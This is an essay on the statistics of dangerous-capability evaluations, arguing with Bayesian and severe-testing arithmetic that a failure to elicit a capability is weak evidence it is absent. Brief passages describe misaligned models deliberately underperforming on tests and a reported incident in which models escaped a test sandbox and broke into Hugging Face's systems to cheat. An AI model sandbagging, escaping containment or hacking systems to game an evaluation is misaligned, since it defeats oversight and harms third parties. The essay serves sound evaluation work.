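# Why failing to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence that it is absent

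## What does it mean to say that a model could not do something dangerous?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers have focused on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that could speed up their own development or act against the people running them. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model. They also give early access to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR and SecureBio, which run tests too.

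Developers use the results of dangerous-capability tests to help decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to put around it, and how closely to guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides this process into four steps. Testers identify the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. The steps leave out the case where the model fails. In that case, the paper observes, developers rely on an unstated assumption that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is therefore safe to deploy.

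Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, is a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as one of two versions of the same underlying model. The other version, Fable, is open to everyone and has safeguards that block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to organisations that apply and pass a check. Anthropic sorts its models by two biological and chemical thresholds, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.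 Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 past CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic decided again in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes part of the evidence. Teams used the model to write reports on set scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders scored the reports. The model plainly helped, since 13 of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. For CB-2 this is a null result, meaning that the testers did not get the model to show the capability. (In an experiment comparing groups of people, the term also covers finding no significant effect.) thezvi agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to state what score would have reversed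 it.

### Four claims from one failure

Someone who reads that Mythos 5.2 "could not do it" might take away any of these:

1. About the runs: the reports that these teams wrote with the model scored badly.
2. About the procedure: teams like these, using the model in this way, will go on scoring badly.
3. About the actor: nobody of a stated kind, such as a criminal group or a state laboratory, could get a feasible plan out of the model.
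4. About the model: it lacks the ability, whoever is asking.

Only the claim about the runs is an observation, and even that one relies on the graders. The claim about the procedure assumes that the runs were typical and that there were enough of them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. The claim also assumes that the version people will use behaves like the version that was tested, but behaviour can change quickly between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with OpenAI's outer biological filters switched off, rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused all of them.

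Inferring from a model's failure in testing that an attacker could not succeed with it is a much larger step. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by wording prompts, supplying tools, allowing repeated attempts, using more computing power or training the model further. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise. Testers can therefore infer an attacker's failure from their own only if they elicited the model's abilities at least as well as the attacker could. The Mythos tests may not have met this condition. The teams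 reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic said did not necessarily reflect the model's ability and had more to do with particular products and tools. Better tools might have raised the scores.

Barnett and Thiergart list two further assumptions. The testers must have thought of every route to harm that the attacker could find, and success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the real one. If a model could help cause the harm by a route that avoids the proxy task, its failure at the proxy shows little about the harm.

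How dangerous a model is also depends on what the actor already has. CSIS describes expertise, money, materials and facilities as rungs of a ladder, some of which an actor has climbed before using the model. A plan rated 3 out of 10 for feasibility is probably useless to a novice, but a state laboratory might be able to fix it.

The claim that a model could not do something dangerous does not specify who is using the model. It assumes that no procedure would get the model to do it, including procedures that nobody has invented yet, and it is hard to say exactly what this means. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview from the GPT-4 period, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Schiefer illustrate the difficulty with fine-tuning, the further training of a model on examples of a task. If testers train a model on hundreds of thousands of phishing emails, it may only reproduce a template it has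 memorised. If they train it on a handful and it writes a poor email, it may still have an underlying ability that it could have built on. Somewhere between these two amounts of training, fine-tuning begins to add an ability instead of revealing one.

For decisions about risk, it is more useful to define capability relative to an actor. A model is capable of a task if it can succeed at or above a stated rate, given the effort that a stated actor could put in. Under that definition, a release decision usually depends on a claim about what the actor could achieve with the model, but official documents tend to claim less than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cyber operations. Taken literally, this describes what the testers saw.

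### Why a success proves more than a failure

Let *r(e)* be the model's success rate under elicitation procedure *e*, and let *p0* be the lowest rate at which the capability counts as dangerous for the decision at hand. The model is capable, relative to an actor, if at least one procedure within that actor's reach gives *r(e)* ≥ *p0*. One such procedure is enough to show that the model is capable, provided others get the same result when they repeat it. The model is incapable only if *r(e)* stays below *p0* for every procedure within reach, but testers try only a few of them. Evaluators therefore describe their results as lower bounds on what the model can do.

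The success has to be genuine, since a model may have memorised the answer or found a way to cheat. Even a genuine success is evidence only about the kind of task tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat a completed task as conclusive proof of the capability displayed, but are cautious about generalising from it. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test set, one can predict a similar score on other questions from the set. Real attacks are not drawn from the set, and the model may do better on them than one would predict from its score.

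When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, either it cannot do the task or the testers did not find the way to make it do so, and the score alone does not show which. An interviewer asked Bowman and Schiefer how confident they would be that a capability was absent if their team had spent a lot of time trying to elicit it and had seen nothing. Bowman answered, "Not very." He thought there was some reason to be at least somewhat confident, but that even a pretty good job of elicitation is a large project and easy to get wrong. Schiefer said that elicitation is still an art rather than a science, and that outside audits face a further difficulty because the people who know best how to elicit capabilities from Anthropic's models work at Anthropic.

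Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally from the same difficulty that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on what a model can do. Their main premise is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's abilities as well as anyone could. Testers therefore cannot rule out that further training, a new scaffold or an untried way of using the model would turn a failure into a success. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark, and 71% after other researchers built a better scaffold.

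A model may also gain a missing skill through in-context learning, which means picking it up from material in front of it without any retraining. Suppose a dangerous task requires five skills and a model shows partial competence at three. The absence of the other two is weak evidence that the model is safe, because it is hard to predict whether it could learn them from a manual, or from its own earlier attempts, while it works. Even a model that narrowly fails at all five skills might manage the task this way.

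It follows from the definition of capability above that no finite set of failures can prove a capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart also hold that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is missing, which does not follow from the definition. The strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was, and the words "on its own" leave room for that. Catching no pike in an hour of fishing is weak evidence that a lake has none, but catching none after dragging a fine net through it twenty times is strong evidence, though still not proof. Barnett and Thiergart do establish that the fact of failure alone does not show how thorough the search was, so testers have to provide that information separately.

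### Whose effort counts

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to their thesis for misuse. When the danger comes from a person using the model, only the abilities that a person could elicit matter, so testers don't need to know everything the model can do. They must, however, be better than attackers at eliciting those abilities. This is possible in principle, because a developer can give testers access that the public never gets. SecureBio's team, for instance, worked with a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, which OpenAI did not release. Testers may also be able to fine-tune a model that everyone else can use only through a monitored service.

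Testers lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, since attackers can then do whatever the testers did. The advantage also shrinks as the attacker's resources grow. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, and information about states' abilities is classified, so testers cannot easily tell what they would have to match. A state may not bother to coax a model into work that its own experts do better, but it might invest heavily if the model offered something new or made an attack far cheaper.

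Attackers also have more time than testers. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, using any elicitation techniques invented in the meantime. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart judged it extremely likely that the evaluations of the day overlooked important routes to harm or under-elicited the models, so they thought testers did not yet qualify for the exception for misuse.

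When the danger is a misaligned autonomous model, one that acts on aims its developers did not intend, the skill of human attackers no longer limits which capabilities matter. Testers would have to get close to the model's best possible performance, because it may be better at using its abilities than they are at eliciting them. It may cause harm in a way that does not involve any of the proxy tasks people designed. It may also deliberately underperform on tests. Fine-tuning might counter this where people have examples of good performance to train on, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

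An incident in July 2026 gives this worry some support. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident shows models using their skills in a way the evaluation was not designed to measure, although it is not a case of testers ruling out an ability and later finding it.

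Even an autonomous model's abilities seem to have some upper limit, because the model depends on the tools, computing power and network access that it has or can obtain, and those narrow the range of procedures that matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the probabilistic claim that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists among its limitations the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than the company believes.

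How much confidence such an "unlikely" deserves depends on the testing behind it. Suppose one team spends an afternoon typing questions into a chat window, another spends a month fine-tuning the model and building a scaffold for the task, and both report no successes. If the model had the capability, the first team would probably have missed it, while the second would have had a much better chance of finding it. The probability that a testing procedure finds a capability the model has is called the procedure's sensitivity, written *q*. Like capability itself, sensitivity is defined only for a given task, success rate and actor.

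## How far should a failed attempt lower our estimate that the capability is there?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us use a procedure's sensitivity to calculate how far a failed attempt should lower our estimate. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A 30% chance that a claim is true corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The revised odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

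Take a definite claim about a model: with three months and a modest budget, a criminal group could use it to break into a well-defended company network in at least one attempt out of a hundred. Call the model capable if this is true. Testers try to get the model to do it and report a null result. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(null if capable) / P(null if not capable)

The prior odds are the odds that the model is capable before considering the test, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A procedure with sensitivity *q* misses a capable model with probability 1 − *q*. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the probability that testers report the capability in a model that lacks it, so such a model gets a null result with probability 1 − *f*. The likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore (1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*).

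If testers repeat every success and check that the model did not cheat, *f* should be close to zero, and the ratio is then about 1 − *q*. Small errors in *f* hardly change the ratio. When *q* is 0.6, raising *f* from 0 to 0.05 raises the ratio from 0.40 to 0.42.

Doctors interpret negative test results in the same way. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives the same formula for a patient who tests negative. Its scale runs from 0, where the result excludes the disease, to 1, where it has no diagnostic value.

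### A worked example with a 30% prior

Suppose testers estimate a 30% chance that the model is capable, so that 300 of 1,000 models in the same position would be capable. Suppose also that there are three test procedures that differ only in sensitivity, with *f* set to zero for simplicity.

| Sensitivity (*q*) | Capable models found | Capable models missed | All null results | Chance that a model with a null is capable |
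|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 270 | 970 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 180 | 120 | 820 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 285 | 15 | 715 | 2% |

For the middle row, multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by 0.4 gives 0.17, a probability of about 15%. All three teams would report no successes, yet a reader who began at 30% should end at 28% after reading one team's report, or at 2% after reading another's instead.

*Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of laboratory tests for a grapevine disease, uses a rule of thumb for such ratios. A ratio below 0.1 makes a large and often conclusive difference, 0.1 to 0.2 a moderate one, and 0.2 to 0.5 a small one. By this rule, the procedure with a *q* of 0.95 makes a large difference and the one with a *q* of 0.6 makes a small one. The procedure with a *q* of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.9, which is above all three ranges.

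A weak procedure can still give strong evidence when it succeeds. If the procedure with a *q* of 0.1 reports a false success once in a thousand times, a success multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.001, or 100, and raises the estimate from 30% to about 98%, while a null lowers it to 28%. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences explains that the prior is the average of the probabilities that the possible results would lead to, weighted by how likely each result is. Here a null had about a 97% chance before testing began and was very likely whether or not the model was capable, so it can change the estimate only slightly.

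### Absence of evidence is some evidence of absence

A null result lowers the odds that the capability is present whenever *q* is greater than *f*, because 1 − *q* is then smaller than 1 − *f* and the likelihood ratio of a null is below 1. People often respond to null results with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that it is false under modest conditions. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the slogan in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

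Stephens sets three conditions for treating the absence of a sign as evidence that a thing does not exist. The person looking must not already be certain that the thing exists, the sign must be more probable if it exists than if it does not, and they must use everything else they know. For example, finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there. In that case, clean snow is equally probable whether or not a bear came. The second condition also fails if nobody looks, because someone who does not look will see no tracks either way. For the same reason, the lack of evidence of danger from an untested model should not change the odds that it has a dangerous capability.

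Stephens adds that his argument does not settle how far the odds should fall. Philosophers of science answer that with the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In the standard example, finding a fossil of an animal intermediate between two living species is good evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is only very weak evidence against it, since few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only some of those. The slogan is therefore a fair warning when *q* is low but mistaken when *q* is high.

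Logic textbooks list the argument from ignorance ("nobody has proved it false, so it is true") as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments with nothing wrong in their form. "This drug is safe, because nobody has found side effects" has the same form, and may be an excellent argument if somebody has run proper trials. The failure to disprove ghosts is a poor reason to believe in them, because our tests for ghosts have hardly any sensitivity and the prior is low. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) conclude more generally that strong and weak arguments of this kind differ in their probabilities, not their structure.

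Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, show that with a 50% prior and an informative test, a positive result is more conclusive than a negative one if the test is better at ruling out a property that is absent than at detecting one that is present. Tests for dangerous capabilities probably fit this description, because checking a success is much easier than finding one. If a test detects the capability in 60% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 0.1% of models that lack it, a success raises the 50% estimate to 99.8%, whereas a failure leaves a 29% chance that the model is capable.

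Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people reason in this way. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and asked how convinced one of the speakers should now be, from 0 to 10. Positive arguments scored 4.53 on average and negative ones 4.27. Arguments from a reliable source scored 5.58, and arguments from an unreliable one 3.21. The source's reliability affected the ratings far more than whether the argument was negative, which is roughly what the theory recommends. The experiment does not show that readers can judge the reliability of a technical evaluation, which is harder than telling a research body from passers-by on television.

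Another of their examples also applies to AI testing. If a railway timetable does not list Hatfield among a train's stops, the train does not stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. If a colleague has not said that he will miss the staff picnic, this means little when nobody has replied to the invitation and a lot when everyone else has. The more complete the list, the stronger the inference. For a null result, the list is the methods the testers have tried, and they do not know how many other methods might make the model show the capability.

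Brewer objects to this approach in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*. On what Brewer calls the Probabilistic View, absence counts as evidence only when one would strongly expect to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect that, yet they often appeal to missing evidence. Brewer argues instead that these appeals are justified because they prompt scientists to investigate related hypotheses. The odds rule avoids the objection about strong expectations because it requires only that a find be more probable if the thing exists, and it gives a poor search little weight. Brewer's alternative is useful to testers, because a null result from a weak procedure barely changes the odds but is a good reason to investigate why the model failed.

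### Why a high attack success rate does not make a null informative

Testers who play the part of attackers, called red-teamers, usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the harmful output. A high rate does not show that the procedure is sensitive, so it does not justify trusting the procedure when it finds nothing. Kaur (2026) explains why in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research laboratory of a company, APIsec. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and the central formula is the likelihood ratio above, raised to a power for repeated trials.

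Kaur compares the probability that the procedure elicits harm from a model of elevated risk, which corresponds to *q*, with the probability that it elicits harm from a model of acceptable risk, which corresponds to *f*. The comparison shows that a model of acceptable risk may still produce the harmful output occasionally, which is easy to miss from the name "false-positive rate". If the threshold is one success in a hundred attempts, a model that succeeds once in two hundred does not count as capable, but testers who make enough attempts will see it succeed. For models just below the threshold, *f* can therefore be large without any error by the testers, and the shortcut of 1 − *q* then makes a null result look like stronger evidence than it is.

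Kaur measures evidence in bits. One bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous, two bits quarter them, and a failed attempt provides log₂((1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*)) bits. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models (*q*) and 10% of acceptable ones (*f*). If it fails, the odds fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is 3.17 bits. Suppose a second campaign also succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but against 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the graders pass any plan that sounds plausible. If it fails, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent failures of the second campaign add up to 2.92 bits, still less than one failure of the first.

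With the 30% prior, one failure of the discriminating campaign lowers the probability to about 4.5%. One failure of the lenient campaign lowers it only to 22%, and five lower it to 5%. If a campaign's success rate is 90% against both dangerous and non-dangerous models, a null provides no evidence and the probability stays at 30%. The discriminating and lenient campaigns have the same 90% success rate against dangerous models, so a reader can't tell from that rate alone how to weigh a null. Kaur chose these figures to illustrate the structure and did not measure them on any real procedure.

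The same arithmetic shows that a failure can be stronger evidence than a success, contrary to the usual rule. Kaur takes a list of 520 prompts and compares two hypotheses, that the model responds harmfully to one prompt in a hundred or to one in two hundred. If no response is harmful, the odds on the worse hypothesis fall by a factor of nearly 14. If exactly one is harmful, they still fall by a factor of nearly 7, because the worse model would have produced about five. When both rates are ten times lower, a clean run divides the odds by only 1.3 and a single harmful response raises them by a factor of about 1.5, so the success is again the stronger evidence. A single success settles whether the model can do something at all, but it is only one data point about how often the model does it, and a clean run may be stronger evidence on that question.

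### Does a null count against "capable under some procedure"?

Kaur makes a much stronger claim about a broader hypothesis, under which a model is "capable" if some elicitation procedure, whoever invents it, would get the harmful output from it. Kaur argues that a null result then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however many trials were run, because "under a rare-event distribution" a capable model is nearly as likely to produce a null result as an incapable one.

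The formula applies to the broader hypothesis too, so the claim amounts to saying that *q* is close to zero for it. Rarity alone does not guarantee this. If a capable model produces the output in one prompt out of a thousand, 100 prompts will fail to elicit it about 90% of the time, but 5,000 will fail less than 1% of the time. A null result can stay uninformative "whatever *n* is" only if the model's rate under the procedure is zero, or so small that no feasible number of trials would matter. Kaur assumes such a rate but does not show that it is usual.

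It is more realistic to suppose that the testers' procedure would detect some forms of the capability and miss others. The 30% prior might then combine a 20% chance that the model has the capability in a form the procedure finds 95% of the time with a 10% chance that it has the capability in a form only an untried method would reveal. The overall *q* is then 0.63, and a null result lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 30% to about 14%, of which roughly 12 points come from the hidden form. Repeating the same procedure could never lower the total below 12.5%.

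Kaur is right about the hidden 10 points but wrong about the other 20. Whether a null result is nearly worthless as evidence against the broad hypothesis depends on how we divide the prior between these two parts, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine that division. Someone who agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that new scaffolds and further training often turn failures into successes will put a large share in the hidden part. That share is smaller when the question is about a particular actor, because methods beyond that actor's reach no longer count.

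### How much evidence a release decision needs

A probability of 2% sounds low, but whether it is low enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Kaur derives the standard from an ordinary calculation of expected costs. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a capable model, measured in units of the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. If the probability that the model is capable is *P*, releasing it has an expected cost of *P* × *L* and delaying it has an expected cost of 1 − *P*. Release is the better choice when *P*/(1 − *P*), the posterior odds, is no greater than 1/*L*. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the test result has to satisfy

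likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × prior odds)

With an *L* of 100 and a 30% prior, the right-hand side is 1/(100 × 0.43), or 0.023. A single null result meets this threshold only if *q* is at least about 0.98. The best procedure in the example above has a *q* of 0.95, which is too low. A null result from it leaves a 2.1% chance that the model is capable, so releasing the model has an expected loss of 2.1 units, compared with about 1 unit for a delay.

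The table below gives the sensitivity that one null would need for other priors and other values of *L*, with *f* near zero.

| Prior probability that the model is capable | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no test needed | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

An *L* of 1,000 is reasonable for harms on the scale of an epidemic, and the right-hand column shows that release then requires a procedure that almost never misses. The left-hand column shows that when the prior is low and the stakes are modest, the rule permits release even if the test was weak. With an *L* of 100, a developer who begins with a 1% prior may release after a null from almost any procedure, including the one with a *q* of 0.1. The prior then justifies the decision and the null adds almost nothing, but a system card (the document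 in which a developer reports its tests of a model) would probably cite the null.

The rule allows only release or delay, but developers can also release a model with safeguards or to a short list of customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. These measures lower *L* because fewer people can misuse the model if it turns out to be capable. Cutting *L* from 100 to 10 lowers the sensitivity required at a 30% prior from 0.98 to 0.77, and may be easier than improving the test by the same margin.

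### The prior and the sensitivity are both estimates

Testers have to estimate the prior. They might base it on how earlier models did, on the new model's results in related tasks, or on expert judgement, and reasonable people will disagree. After a null with a *q* of 0.6, someone who began at 5% ends at about 2%, while someone who began at 60% ends at about 38%, but both agree that the null multiplied the odds by 0.4. It therefore makes sense for testers to publish this ratio, or the *q* behind it, and let readers supply their own priors. If a reader's prior already reflects an early run of the same test, a later null from that test deserves less weight, because some of the same evidence would otherwise be counted twice.

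The ratio still depends partly on opinion, because the overall *q* of 0.63 came from splitting the 30% into 20 and 10 points, and a different split would have changed it. Any single figure for sensitivity averages over the ways a model could be capable and over how capable it might be. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) includes the second kind of variation in a mathematical model of testing, using a function that assigns a detection rate to each level of danger the testers look for. A procedure might reliably catch a model that breaks into networks half the time but usually miss one that does so once in a hundred attempts, although both are capable by the definition above.

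Readers outside the testing team have even less to go on, because they cannot estimate *q* without knowing the prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, states that a claim about capability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers elicited it. The most direct way to measure *q* is to run the procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Kaur writes that almost no laboratories report the result of such a check. The other rate, *f*, is even harder to estimate because it concerns models of acceptable risk, but a pessimistic guess errs on the safe side by making the null result look weaker.

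The search for Air France flight 447 shows what can go wrong when testers are unsure of *q*. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Its two flight recorders carried beacons that give off a sound signal in water. According to *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), ships listened for the beacons for 31 days, until the batteries should have run out, and heard nothing. Searchers did not find the wreckage until April 3, 2011.

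*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that the ships listening for the aircraft's beacons appear to have passed over the crash site. The beacons had failed, and if later searchers had treated that area as cleared, they would not have found the aircraft. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) agrees that the right approach is a joint calculation of where the wreck might be and whether the beacons were working. After a search that detects no signal, the probability that the wreck is in the searched area falls, and the probability that the beacons have failed rises.

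The same method applies to a capability test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the testers' scaffold worked, giving a *q* of 0.95, and a 50% chance that a fault in it cut *q* to 0.1. The update from a single null result depends only on the average *q*, 0.525, so the 30% estimate falls to about 17%. The null also raises the probability that the scaffold was faulty from 50% to 58%, because faulty scaffolds produce more nulls.

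The possibility of a fault also limits how far a null result can lower our estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the procedure could not have found anything, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.1, however good the procedure is when it works. For the decision with an *L* of 100 and a 30% prior, the ratio has to fall to 0.023. The testers would therefore need to be about 98% sure that nothing had disabled the test, even if a working version never missed. If there is a 5% chance that operational problems like those in the Mythos 5.2 tests hid a capability, a null result from that set-up cannot meet the standard.

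## When has the claim that a model cannot do a task been severely tested?

The Bayesian account needs a prior, but another tradition in the philosophy of science does not. On this view, a model's failure on a test supports the claim that it cannot do a task only if the model would probably have passed had it been able to do the task.

The idea of severe testing goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute that hypothesis. Rubin (2025) describes Popper's measure of severity in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*. The measure is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. Popper also wanted the second probability to be well below one half,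 so that the evidence would be surprising without the hypothesis.

Null results rarely meet this demand. If the model had a 30% chance of being capable given background knowledge, as in the worked example, even the procedure with a sensitivity of 0.95 had a 71.5% chance of finding nothing. Popper's measure is then only 1.4. If experts had been 90% sure that the model was capable, the chance of a null result would have been 14.5% and the measure about 7. Failing to find a capability that nobody expected is therefore weak support for its absence, but this calculation uses background beliefs in much the same way as a prior.

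The philosopher Deborah Mayo kept Popper's idea and replaced his measure with the error rates of the test. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, set two conditions for a claim to pass a severe test:

- S-1: the data agree with the claim.
- S-2: if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

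Severity is the probability in S-2. Suppose a student gets a very high score on a hard exam, and students who haven't learned most of the material almost never score that high. Her score is good evidence that she has learned most of it. The same score on an easy exam would fit that claim equally well, but it would be weaker evidence because an unprepared student might have got it too.

Severity depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so the same result can test one claim severely and another weakly. It is not the probability that the claim is true. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) treats a result as a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have, had it been present. The same standard applies to tests for a dangerous capability that find none.

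### The fallacy of acceptance

A significance test starts from a reference hypothesis, such as "this chemical adds no risk", and rejects it if the data differ enough from what it predicts. If they do not, people often conclude that the hypothesis is true. Jerzy Neyman, who helped invent these tests, called this "a little rash". Before accepting the hypothesis, he wanted to know how likely the test was to detect a departure that mattered, and he suggested a probability of at least 0.95.

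Mayo and Spanos call the mistake a fallacy of acceptance and illustrate it with Ms Rosy. The reference hypothesis is that a quantity averages at most 12. Testers take 100 measurements, giving the sample average a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 0.2, and will reject the hypothesis if the sample average exceeds 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so they do not reject it. Ms Rosy infers that the true average is no higher than 12.1.

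But if the true average were 12.1, the sample average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, the result would be at least as reassuring as hers, so the severity of her claim is 0.16. The same data severely test the weaker claim that the true average is no higher than 13. If it were 13, the sample average would almost certainly have exceeded 12.3, so this claim has a severity of 0.9997.

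In symbols, with μ for the true average and μ1 for the limit in the claim, the severity after a non-rejection is

SEV(μ ≤ μ1) = P(a sample average above the one observed, if μ = μ1)

The formula uses μ1 because any larger true average would make a higher sample average more probable, so the severity is at least this large for every true average above μ1.

The severity calculation uses the observed result, whereas statistical power is the probability, fixed in advance, that a study detects an effect of a stated size. In the same set-up, the test has a power of only 0.17 to detect a true average of 12.2. But if the sample average is 11.8, the claim that the true average is at most 12.2 has a severity of 0.977, because a true average of 12.2 would produce a higher sample average about 98% of the time.

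### Zero successes in ten attempts

Suppose a model tries a task *n* times, with the same chance of success each time and no attempt affecting another, and fails every time. The claim is that its success rate is below *p*. If the rate were exactly *p*, the chance of failing all *n* times would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Any other outcome includes at least one success and agrees less well with the claim, so

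severity of "the rate is below *p*" = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives these values:

| Claim about the success rate | Severity after 0 of 10 |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 0.999 |
| Below 30% | 0.97 |
| Below 20% | 0.89 |
| Below 10% | 0.65 |
| Below 5% | 0.40 |
| Below 1% | 0.10 |

Ten failures are fairly good evidence that the model succeeds less than one time in five. Taking them to show a rate below 5% repeats Ms Rosy's mistake, because a model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. If the decision depends on whether the rate is below 1%, as it did for the criminal group in the earlier example, ten failures hardly test the relevant claim.

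Some testers instead report the capability only if at least three of ten attempts succeed. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 then lead to the same verdict, but the claim that the model's success rate is below 20% has severity 0.89, 0.62 and 0.32 respectively. Readers can't see this difference if the report gives only the verdict.

### What a prompt, a benchmark and an expert campaign each probe

The simplest basis for saying that a model cannot do a task is a single prompt that got a poor answer. That one failure gives a severity of 0.05 to the claim that the model's success rate is below 5%, 0.5 to "below 50%", and 0.95 to "below 95%". It is therefore a severe test only of the claim that the model does not succeed almost every time it gets that exact prompt.

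A paper may not even report which settings it used with its one prompt. *Frontier Lag* counts a paper as failing on elicitation if the paper ran a model at default effort when a scaffolded baseline already existed for that model family. It also counts papers as failing if they do not report whether they gave a tool-using model its tools, or whether they turned on extended reasoning in a model that has it. A failure without tools does not test the claim that the model would also fail with them.

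A benchmark run provides many more attempts. If a model fails all 100 tasks in a set, the claim that it solves fewer than 5% of such tasks has a severity of 0.994. The rate now describes a kind of task, and the severity applies only to the model with this scaffold and these settings. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% with one scaffold and later 71% with a better one. The first score was decent evidence about the model with the original scaffold. But that run would have produced the same 5% whether or not a better scaffold was possible, so it did not test the claim that the model could not exploit most of the flaws.

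Safety arguments often need the wider claim that a model cannot do a task with any scaffold. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the usual form of an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Developers break the harm down into capabilities and define tasks for each. They turn the results into a probability that the model can solve each task, then combine these into a probability that it has each capability. The wider claim enters when they turn a score into a probability that the model "can" solve a task. If testers used one scaffold, the score alone supports only a claim about the model with that scaffold.

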